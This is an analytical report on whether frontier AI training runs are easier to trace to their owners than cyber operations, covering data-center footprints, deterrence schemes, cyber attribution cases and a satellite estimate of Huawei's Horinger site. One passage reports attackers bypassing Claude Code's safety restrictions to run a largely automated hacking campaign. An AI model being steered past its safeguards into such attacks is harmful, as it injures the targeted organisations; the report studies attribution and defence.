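# Are frontier AI training runs easier to attribute than cyber operations?

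## What it means to attribute a training run or a cyber operation

Attributing an activity means assigning responsibility for it to a particular person, organisation or state. Governments and security companies have long attributed cyber operations, in which someone breaks into other people's computers to spy, steal or do damage. More recently, arms control researchers have asked how far attribution works for the large computations that produce artificial intelligence (AI) models. A frontier training run, which produces a model near the best available at the time, takes thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a town, purpose-built halls and many staff. A common claim is therefore that outsiders can trace such a run to its owner far more easily than a hack.

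The counterclaim concerns much smaller projects. A person of modest means can download a model that a company has published, modify it on a few machines, and release the result anonymously. The modified model may then be as deniable as malware. Both claims could be true, since the activities they describe differ in size by several orders of magnitude. The dispute is over how small a project must be before tracing stops working, and how much of the harm people fear from AI could come from projects that small.

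### Four questions inside one word

Someone who calls an activity easy or hard to attribute may be answering any of four questions: whether outsiders noticed it, whether they recognised what it was, whether they named its owner, and whether the owner could still plausibly deny it. Detection is only the first of these. For example, an analyst can spot a large new building on a satellite image before anyone knows whose it is. The same four questions apply to every case below.

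A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million. (Epoch AI's catalogue of buildings covers only large sites, so a fuller search would locate more.) Knowing the building may also not reveal who is using the chips. Data center landlords seldom disclose their tenants, as an article in Lawfare points out, so the building may belong to a property company and the computation inside it to somebody else.

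Governments can be slow to accept what they have detected, even when the evidence is good. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test. In the days and weeks after the explosion, paper filters on British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended until they saw corroborating intelligence. Attribution was not the difficulty, because only the Soviet Union could plausibly have built the bomb. The essay argues that nothing like those filters is likely to exist for detecting the arrival of a superhuman AI.

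Deniability depends on the audience. A government may be certain who the owner is from intercepted messages that it will not publish, and the owner can then keep denying ownership to everyone else.

### How a model comes to exist

Most current AI systems rest on deep learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In deep learning, data passes through a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a number called a "weight" sets the strength of each connection between units. Developers train the network by feeding it a very large number of examples and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce its errors. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips to run it can do what the original developer can do with it. Developing a leading system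 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report.

A developer needs much less money once the weights exist. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. A fine-tune is an existing model trained a little further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Derivative is a wider term for any model built from another's weights, including through large further training runs. In distillation, a developer asks an existing model a great many questions and trains a different model on the answers, which requires no access to the weights. Each of these routes gives the newcomer some of the original's ability without its physical footprint, meaning the buildings, cooling, power, chips, suppliers and staff that an activity needs and that outsiders can observe.

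The footprint of a frontier run follows from arithmetic. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and this is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds.

An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit for counting computing power, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take one chip about 2,400 years, or ten thousand chips about three months. A run of that size is within the range, 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, where four proposed international agreements compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would start to ban training outright.

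The chips must also work in sync. Each handles part of the data or the model, and they must combine their corrections to the weights before the next step can begin, so a slow link delays the whole cluster. This exchange happens many thousands of times. Training therefore relies on dense groups of chips connected by very fast optical networks, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes, and developers have tended to put those groups on one site or a few.

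### From chips to megawatts

Power is the most convenient measure of how conspicuous such a site is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. Ten thousand would then draw 13 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder 10 MW for the same number of chips, although both estimates start from the same Nvidia datasheet. The difference matters little because machines in a large training run average 70–80% of their rated maximum power, which they can sustain for months, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). That reduces 13 MW to 9–10 MW, before cooling.

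An electricity company will notice a new customer of that size, but it may not recognise the customer as an AI developer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is most likely an undercount. They also point to smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run day and night, and to 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. They conclude that a steady 10 MW load does not by itself show that a site is being used for AI. Satellite images of the cooling equipment help, but they are less useful for smaller sites.

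An analyst who establishes that a building is full of AI chips may still not know whether they are training a new model or answering queries from users of an existing one. Engineers call the second activity inference, and it often accounts for most of the energy used. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI between two older arms control problems. A missile silo is recognisable, but an outside observer cannot tell whether a fermenter is making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is large, like a silo, but like a fermenter it can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programmes. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, still calls a large frontier run a "reasonably visible industrial event", though that description fits the run's size better than its purpose.

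### What an intrusion takes

An intrusion into a computer network requires far fewer resources than a frontier training run. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes how an intrusion usually proceeds. The attackers study the target, prepare tools and servers, gain a first foothold, acquire wider permissions and move from machine to machine until they reach what they came for. They may repeat some stages several times, and a mistake at any stage can expose the operation. Preparation may take months. It requires skilled people and some servers, which the attackers can rent or hijack.

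Investigators cannot identify an attacker for certain from the tools alone, because tools are easy to copy. WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive outbreaks of 2017, both used EternalBlue, a leaked method of attack. Investigators therefore look at the servers, the motive, intercepted communications, and the slips and habits of the human operators. Each further attempt gives them more clues. Lohn is undecided about how AI will affect this evidence. If many attackers use similar AI systems, or use them to imitate one another, they will leave fewer human traces. But AI may also help investigators make sense of scattered evidence, and an attacker's customised system may leave marks of its own.

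The usual comparison of sizes leaves out where each activity takes place. An intrusion happens on the victim's computers, so once the victim notices it, investigators can examine the logs and malware at leisure. A training run happens entirely on premises that its owner controls or rents. It has no victim, and outsiders can examine only its footprint. The run is therefore much more conspicuous from a distance, but the intrusion provides richer evidence up close. Lohn comes close to the common claim, observing that AI depends on chips and physical data centers more than most earlier digital technologies did, but adds that this dependence could fade if AI comes to need fewer resources.

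### Why a rival would want the owner's name

The answers matter most when one state hopes to stop another from building something dangerous. The best-known scheme for doing so comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that major powers would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it, which could destroy them. The expectation of sabotage would hold each state back, much as the expectation of retaliation holds back nuclear powers. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

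Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage against developers' messages and devices. The next steps are covert interference with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and missile strikes, followed by hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. All of this assumes that rivals can observe one another's projects. They hope for inspections in time, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty and its unarmed surveillance flights, but they are already confident about satellites. They say a giant American project in the desert would be "easily observed by satellite", and they expect satellite images to reveal undeclared data centers just as easily.

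They are less optimistic about cyber operations. AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace to a particular attacker, which could tempt more states to try them. Some attacks on a rival's training would leave few signs of intrusion, since training runs are erratic enough to hide the damage. The authors do not conclude in any of these passages that training is easier to attribute than hacking, though a reader could infer it by combining these remarks with the ones about satellites. The passages belong to separate arguments.

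How much MAIM depends on identifying a project's owner varies with the kind of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on an old distinction in deterrence theory between denial, which threatens to make the unwanted project fail, and punishment, which threatens to hurt its owner in some other way, such as through sanctions. Punishment requires knowing who the owner is. A saboteur who wants to wreck a data center needs its location and good grounds for thinking that the work inside is dangerous. But even a strategy of pure denial requires some knowledge of the owner, because a threat meant to stop a project before anyone attacks it has to reach whoever can call the project off. A state considering a missile strike will also want to know exactly whose building it would hit.

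Critics of the scheme have raised attribution in a different sense, that of identifying who launched an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney include visibility and attribution as separate items among the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable. A state could see missiles coming, and it knew who had launched them. They doubt that either condition carries over to AI, because development may move to concealed or dispersed sites and an AI-run attack could mimic another country's coding style. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because the prospect of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can tell who carried it out. That may well be right about the saboteur, but it doesn't address who owns the project under threat. As for hiding the project, they point to hardware worth billions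 of dollars, in data centers so large and hot that a developer could not easily put them underground.

### Arnold's four objections

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case against the assumption that rivals can watch each other.

Arnold mainly objects that states would monitor the wrong things under MAIM. Chips, computing capacity and data centers may be poor indicators of how close a state is to superintelligence, since new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model it had built comparatively cheaply.

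Speed is another difficulty, because spies and inspectors need to see progress while there is still time to react. A sudden breakthrough could leave almost no time, and a government that fears one may prefer to strike early on weak evidence.

Arnold also expects development to be scattered. At least a dozen laboratories in the United States work on frontier models, some across several sites, and there are more in Europe and China. Intelligence services would have to monitor all of these laboratories.

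Finally, spying on a rival's progress is dangerous. A spy who can measure that progress can usually steal from the rival too, and the rival may respond with secrecy, disinformation or retaliation.

These objections affect some of the four questions more than others. Scattered laboratories make activity harder to notice, poor proxies make it harder to recognise, and the hazards of espionage make both tasks riskier. But Arnold hardly disputes that a state that has found a large project could tell whose it is. In one of the article's examples, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. Washington knows the owner from the start and misjudges only the purpose. Arnold discusses cyberattacks as a means of sabotage and as a weapon that superintelligence might improve, but does not compare any of this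 with hacking. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but reply that it would do so in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

Dispersal is the objection most relevant to ownership. Daley treats a clandestine cluster as a detection problem, and a single run shared among several firms or countries as an accounting and attribution problem. Even if every building used in the shared run were visible and had a known operator, an observer might still not be able to tell that the buildings were part of one run, or who was directing it.

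### A preparation, an act and a release

The comparison between training and hacking is also uneven because a training run is preparation and harms nobody by itself, while an intrusion has a victim. Training is closer to writing malware and setting up servers, which outsiders seldom see, and an intrusion is closer to using a finished model to do something harmful.

A model's release or use is a third thing to attribute, besides the training run and the cyber operation, and the physical footprint gives little help with it because model weights pass over the internet like any other file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release and that people can run them where nobody monitors the results, which makes misuse harder to trace. Daley remarks that a monitor who discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied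 the model has gained information but no warning. If the model is a derivative, an investigator may need to identify the developer who trained the original, the person who altered it and the person now using it. The investigator could identify the developer within minutes from the model's published description and never learn who the other two were.

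## How long it takes to name the authors of cyber operations

Researchers have come to accept that state agencies can often identify who carried out a cyber operation, though scholars once took it for granted that such operations were hard to trace. The "attribution problem" used to be among the most discussed questions in the study of cyber conflict, according to the journal article *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, because a government that cannot tell who attacked it has trouble responding. Public accusations between governments, once extremely rare, have become a fairly ordinary policy tool. People who call training runs easier to trace than cyber operations usually assume that cyber operations are hard to trace, so their claim is somewhat weaker if hackers are easier to identify than commonly thought.

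### How investigators get to a name

*APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, describes in unusual detail how the company traced seven years of industrial espionage to a unit of the Chinese army. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that keeps returning to its victims' networks. The number labels a group whose identity analysts may not yet know.

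The group worked through more than a thousand intermediate servers around the world, and much of the evidence came from those that Mandiant could monitor. Over two years, Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins by operators to these servers through Microsoft's remote-access program. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were traced to China, and in 97% of the sessions the operator's keyboard was set to Simplified Chinese. The program picks up that setting automatically, so the operators may not have known they were revealing it. The group also used a relay tool to pass traffic between its computers and its victims. Of the 614 addresses that Mandiant saw the group use with that tool, 613 belonged to four networks in Shanghai.

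Code was less useful. The group had two programs for stealing email that Mandiant had not seen anyone else use, but other Chinese groups shared some of its malware. Code can also point to the wrong country. The Hacker News reported in 2021 that researchers at Check Point had found evidence that Chinese hackers had an American hacking tool years before it leaked. An analyst who recognised the tool and checked nothing else would have blamed the United States.

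Investigators can infer a motive from the choice of victims. Of the 141 organisations that Mandiant knew APT1 had stolen from, 115 were in the United States, and nearly all the others worked in English. Their industries matched those that China had declared strategic, including four of the seven in its five-year plan. Other states and companies might want the same secrets, so this evidence is weak on its own.

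Operators also make mistakes that help identify them. One member of APT1 registered email accounts with a Shanghai phone number, and another, who used the nickname SuperHard, disclosed a location in the city's Pudong New Area. Such clues can stay online for years before anyone connects them. In November 2026, KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* traced the administrator of Qilin, then the world's most active ransomware operation, to a 36-year-old man in St Petersburg through errors he had made over the previous decade. (Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.) Qilin had been operating since September 2022.

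Analysts also look at working hours. If a group's logins run from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in one time zone and stop for a country's public holidays, its members are probably salaried staff in that country. But several countries may share the zone, and a careful group can change its schedule.

### A building in Shanghai

Mandiant traced the internet addresses to networks serving Pudong, a district of about five million people. To identify who in the district was responsible, the company used public information about Unit 61398, a military unit based there. Much of that information concerned the unit's physical footprint.

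A construction firm finished a new headquarters for the unit in early 2007, and satellite images from about 2006 and 2008 show the site before and after construction. The building has 12 storeys and 130,663 square feet of space. Mandiant estimated that it held offices for about 2,000 people, which may be too high, since each person would have only about 65 square feet. The unit also had other buildings nearby, a clinic and a kindergarten. It recruited at universities, looking for graduates with computing skills and good English. Mandiant found an internal memo online from the state-owned China Telecom, which recommended giving the unit fibre-optic connections at the army's own price because national defence was important.

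Hacking on this scale therefore needs premises, cables and staff, much as AI development does. But an analyst studying the building from above could not have told computer espionage from other military office work. Mandiant knew what to look for because it had first spent years inside the victims' networks.

The company also admitted that it could not rule out another secret organisation of Chinese speakers, with the same resources and mission, operating just outside the unit's gates, though it called this unlikely. China's Defence Ministry had already said in January 2013, a month before the report appeared, that accusing its military without conclusive evidence was groundless. China could still deny involvement after the report, but the denial was much less plausible.

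Mandiant took years to reach this conclusion. The earliest intrusions it knew of dated from 2006, and in January 2010 it still said that nobody could determine how far the Chinese government was involved.

### Evidence that governments keep to themselves

Governments can draw on sources that companies lack, such as intercepted messages, informants and access to the attackers' machines. They seldom show this material. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Paulus and Rupp, 2023) compares 164 official attributions: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. All described the operation, but only some mentioned any evidence, and very few stated how confident the government was.

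Governments withhold evidence because an attacker who learns how investigators identified it can avoid the same error next time. *Contested public attributions* examines a drawback of this secrecy at length. The accused state and anyone else with a motive can offer a rival story, and the public has little basis for choosing between the accounts.

### What the European repository counts

The best public source on how long attribution takes is the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Its staff collect reports from more than 220 public sources and 600 Twitter accounts and code each incident on 60 variables. The dataset lists attributions in a separate file, because several people may attribute the same incident at different times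 and to different culprits.

EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which starts in 2022, sorts these attributions by who made them and how. Technical attributions usually come from security companies and are based on the attackers' tools and methods. Political attributions come from officials, openly in a speech or press release or unofficially in remarks to journalists. Legal attributions are made in order to prosecute or to declare that a state has broken a norm, and they regularly come with evidence that others can check, while official political statements usually include less. The tracker also records self-attribution, in which the attackers claim responsibility.

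Most of the attributions in the tracker came within four months of the start of the incident, but some took 50 months or longer. Attackers' own claims and unofficial remarks tend to come sooner than official and legal attributions. The average delay has been falling.

The four-month figure covers only incidents that someone has attributed, so it can make attribution look quicker than it is. Suppose investigators name a culprit in 40 of 100 intrusions, 30 of them within four months. Three-quarters of the attributions would be fast, but 70 of the 100 intrusions would still be unattributed after four months. The tracker also counts each attribution of an incident separately. If a security company blames a group in the first week and a foreign ministry blames a state two years later, the same incident counts as one fast attribution and one slow one.

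The data are also biased in the other direction, because EuRepoC measures from the start of the intrusion, which may be long before anyone notices it. APT1 kept its access to a victim's network for an average of 356 days, and in one case for almost five years. Investigators cannot attribute an intrusion within four months of its start if the victim takes a year to discover it.

It is harder to establish how many incidents are never attributed. EuRepoC states that the vast majority of the incidents it records are eventually attributed. Yet *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026), which uses the same repository, counts 179 operations against members of the European Union (EU) in 2025 and describes most of them as unattributed. The researchers examined the data in early February 2026, so some attributions may not have been made yet. The difference in region could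 also matter. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither source gives an overall percentage.

Ransomware is the exception in the EU data, because gangs need their victims to know whom to pay. By early 2026, public reports had tied 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks recorded in the EU in 2025 to a named gang. The name is often only a brand that isn't linked to any known country. Even a gang's own claim may not establish who carried out an attack. In September 2025, a ransomware attack on a supplier of check-in software disrupted at least seven European airports. A group called Everest said it had broken into the supplier and taken passenger data, but denied planting the ransomware. European and British cyber agencies thought a second intruder might have been in the system at the same time.

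A group's name can be public for years before anyone shows who is behind it. NoName057(16), the most active attacker in the EU in 2025, has flooded European websites with traffic since March 2022. Most analysts at first thought it was a group of pro-Russian volunteers. Police in twelve countries acted against it in July 2025 and made two arrests, but it was active again within days. The United States and its partners, including at least nine EU members, did not say until December 2025 that a Russian centre established on the Kremlin's behalf had created the group. According to their advisory, the centre's employees had helped to develop the group's software and choose its targets. The group had claimed some of its attacks on its own Telegram channel, so anyone recording those attacks could name a culprit almost at once, but governments took more than three and a half years to publicly link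 the group to the Russian state.

### Incidents that nobody counts

All these figures leave out operations that never became public. An incident enters EuRepoC only if it is noticed and made public, and some kinds of operation are more likely than others to pass each of these steps.

Attackers hide, and the most skilled may be the only people who know that their operation took place. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, or to avoid warning an intruder they are still watching. *Contested public attributions* adds that security companies see only their own customers' networks and investigate only some of what they see. Most of these companies are Western, and they rarely publish anything about Western operations. Wealthy organisations can pay for an investigation, and security companies may investigate attacks on prominent political targets for free because the cases are good advertising,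 but most victims never get an investigation. Governments also choose which of their findings to announce.

In the repository, actors in the United States make more attributions than those in any other country, and most attributions point to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Slovakia makes the most attributions in the EU because a large security company has its headquarters there. Mandiant gave a similar caveat in 2013 about its chart of APT1's victims. The number rose every year, which could mean that the group was becoming more active or that Mandiant was gaining customers.

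Databases of cyber incidents omit undetected operations, so these are not counted as incidents or as failures of attribution. The true share of operations that are publicly attributed must therefore be lower than the share in any such database, and nobody knows by how much. Catalogues of data centers also omit the ones their compilers failed to find, so this gap does not by itself show that training runs are easier to attribute.

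### Five days for a theft, fifteen months for an intrusion

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, malicious code had redirected a transfer to addresses they controlled, and employees noticed only after the money had gone. On 26 February the FBI attributed the theft to a group it calls TraderTraitor (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). The Wilson Center places this group inside the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service.

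Several things made attribution unusually quick in this case. A company notices a $1.5 billion loss at once. Anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency from address to address on public ledgers, although the ledgers do not record who owns an address. The FBI had also been monitoring its suspect, TraderTraitor, since 2022, as SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* points out, and could presumably compare the new theft with earlier ones.

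The FBI also had a practical reason to hurry. The thieves were already converting the money and spreading it across thousands of addresses, and the bureau wanted exchanges to block those addresses. Its notice lists 51 of them but does not explain how the bureau identified North Korea, so readers have to trust the attribution.

Germany took far longer to attribute an intrusion at its air traffic control company, Deutsche Flugsicherung. In August 2024 attackers got into the company's office network, though flights continued as normal. Within about a week, on 1 September, Ukrainska Pravda's *German air traffic control suffered cyberattack, likely by pro-Russian group of hackers* (2024), citing the German magazine Spiegel, named APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, as the suspect. heise online's *Cyber attack on German air traffic control* reported the same suspicion but warned that investigators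 can rarely attribute such attacks reliably, because such groups, unlike ransomware gangs, do not advertise their work.

The government named APT28 on 12 December 2025, more than 15 months after the intrusion. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said it was now certain that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was responsible (Connor, 2025, *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*). He said the proof was an analysis by the German intelligence services, which had recognised the attackers' "handwriting" (Khera, 2025). The Russian embassy called the accusations baseless and absurd.

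Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay was spent investigating. The word "now" suggests that the evidence had improved, but Germany's domestic intelligence service and its partners had publicly tied APT28 to GRU unit 26165 seven months earlier, in a separate case about a campaign against companies that help deliver aid to Ukraine (BfV, 2025). The ministry also made its announcement alongside accusations of election disinformation, on the day it summoned the Russian ambassador. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, judged that the attributions were probably a form of diplomatic pressure.

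Other European cases also suggest that governments attribute operations when it suits them. In May 2025, the EU, NATO and the Czech government responded to a Chinese breach of the Czech foreign ministry's network that dated from 2022. Denmark did not join the December 2025 advisory on NoName057(16) and another pro-Russian group, but nine days later, acting alone, it blamed both groups. Bendiek and colleagues found no case in 2025 in which several countries jointly attributed a specific incident against an EU member. They consider this concerning but unsurprising, because each government decides for itself whom to accuse.

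A long official delay is therefore weak evidence that the culprit was hard to find. The German case doesn't clearly show that cyber attribution is slow, because newspapers had the same answer 15 months before the official attribution. The newspapers could have been wrong, though, and people remember early suspicions more easily when they later prove correct.

### The Shadow Brokers

Some operations remain unattributed, at least in public. On 13 August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that almost certainly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The group had stolen the material in 2013, according to Schneier on Security's *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017). Its releases exposed weaknesses in Cisco routers, Microsoft Windows and Linux mail servers, and included EternalBlue, the exploit used to spread WannaCry and NotPetya.

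Many people first suspected Russia of the Shadow Brokers leak, partly because it came during the Russian hacks around the American presidential election. ITPro's *Was an insider behind the NSA hack?* reported a linguistic analysis that pointed instead to an English-speaking insider. American investigators arrested Harold Martin, a former contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files. In 2019 he was sentenced to nine years in prison for keeping them. Nobody has established that the Shadow Brokers got their material from him. The group kept posting signed messages while he was in custody, so he can't have been acting alone, if he was involved at all. David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said in 2019 that anything could still be true.

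*Ghost hackers* (May 2026) described the case as still unsolved almost ten years after the first leak, with no culprit named. It also notes that prolific groups do get caught. American prosecutors have indicted Russian and Chinese government hackers by name, and police have arrested several members of the extortion gang LAPSUS$.

The differences from the Bybit case may partly explain why nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers. TraderTraitor robs exchanges repeatedly, and each theft gives investigators more evidence about it. The Shadow Brokers are known for one theft, which outsiders learned of only three years later, and the group then fell silent. Any traces they left were on the systems of a secret agency, the NSA, or of someone who worked for it. The NSA may know more than it has said. The group claimed the theft under a name it gave itself, and EuRepoC counts such a claim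 as an attribution even when nobody knows which country the attackers come from.

### When a model does the hacking

All these investigations relied partly on the habits of human operators, and AI may remove some of those habits. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported that Chinese attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against 30 companies and government agencies around the world. They had first bypassed the tool's safety restrictions. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) calls this the first known large cyber campaign to run with minimal human involvement.

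The attackers' use of an AI model made them easier to catch in one respect. A victim normally sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own network, and investigators have to piece together the rest from other victims, some of whom will not talk. An AI company whose model carries out the attacks can see the instructions, the whole list of targets and the accounts the attackers used. It may be able to act before some of the victims know they have been attacked.

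An account doesn't identify the attacker, though, because attackers can open one with false details, pay through an intermediary or steal someone else's. To link an account to the Chinese state, a company has to make the same kind of inference as Mandiant, from addresses, habits and the choice of targets. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, so they have to trust its conclusion, much as they have to trust the FBI's about Bybit.

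The Lawfare article treats attacks that no provider sees as the greater concern. It argues that Anthropic caught this campaign only because the attackers used Anthropic's platform, where a team was watching for abuse, and predicts that the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks will be less visible. That prediction would be hard to check because, according to the article, the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on older methods. Investigators may notice such an attack, and even name its author, without recognising that a model carried it out.

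An attacker can avoid the provider by running a cheap open-weight model on private or rented machines, but loses any advantage the strongest commercial models offer.

An attack carried out by an AI model still leaves some of the older kinds of evidence on the victim's computers. If a model had typed APT1's commands, Mandiant would probably have lost the evidence from keyboard settings and working hours. It would still have had 141 victims in industries that China considered strategic, and somebody would still have had to rent the servers and collect the stolen files.

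## Huawei's Horinger data center measured by satellite

Cyber investigators can usually examine the victim's own machines. Epoch AI had no such access to the data center that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images and public documents to estimate that its computing capacity equals that of about 81,000 H100 chips. This is one of the best cases supporting the claim that outsiders can trace AI development by its physical footprint.

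### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI's analysts first learn of most sites from news reports, company announcements, databases and social media posts, according to its *Methodology*. If these give only a town or county, the analysts look for newly cleared land in free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which are coarse but frequent. They then buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has large cooling units on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators and a substation (which in China is often indoors). Analysts who had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, recognised its buildings there because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

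Horinger was easier to find. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, according to *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's page on the data center. Builders demolished villages to make room for three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings.

An analyst who found the data center in satellite images might not have been able to identify its owner without other records, because other companies have data centers nearby. *Huawei*, a page in the trade directory Baxtel, lists China Mobile data centers less than a mile away and China Telecom ones within two miles.

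### From cooling fans to megawatts

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment has to roughly match the power of the computers inside. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then

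IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

The model's best result is for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model uses these figures to predict a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

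Most estimates are less exact. The specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But the group had already tuned the model on its reference data, so this is a weaker test than it looks. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

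The analysts excluded Horinger's North zone, where one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers and another had no visible cooling equipment. Neither building had changed for at least six months, which gave the analysts some reason to think that the equipment was not just late. Cottier and Bye estimate 286 MW of IT power for the four remaining buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West, which all had dense cooling.

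The analysts then checked whether the buildings were running. In some images, the cooling fans have coloured "ghosts". A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in more than one place. Another image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not count it as running. By August, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

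The published figure for IT power in use is 170 MW, compared with a total capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of occupied server racks in the Horinger New Area. This reduces the total to about 216 MW, and excluding the building that is not yet running lowers it to 170 MW. However, the occupancy rate covers the whole district, and Huawei's AI halls could be much fuller or emptier than average.

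### From megawatts to chips

Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building. Huawei's documents describe "hypernode" servers at the campus, which the company designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips these servers contain from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They concluded that the first building, which was running by June 2025, holds mostly Ascend 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and that the later buildings hold only 910Cs. In total, they estimate 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000.

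The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the top is almost four times the bottom. As a check, the researchers note that Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have taken about 11% of them. This check would have caught an absurd estimate, such as more chips than Huawei had made, but it does little to confirm the estimate because both rely on the same sales data.

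The projections rely more on documents. According to a local government notice, the fourth building passed a completion step around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers. Another building, under construction in August, can reportedly hold 100,000 chips of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series. With both in use, the site would reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW in early 2028. The top of the current range is also 141,000, so Horinger may already have the capacity projected for 2028, though this is unlikely.

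Even with a range this wide, a government could be confident that Huawei had not matched the biggest American site, at least at Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity, has about 14 times Horinger's central estimate. It would still be about eight times larger if the true figure for Horinger were 141,000.

### Why weaker chips make a site easier to see

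Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives that site 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At Horinger, 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents is 2.1 kilowatts each, about two and a half times as much. Horinger therefore has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but uses 18% as much power.

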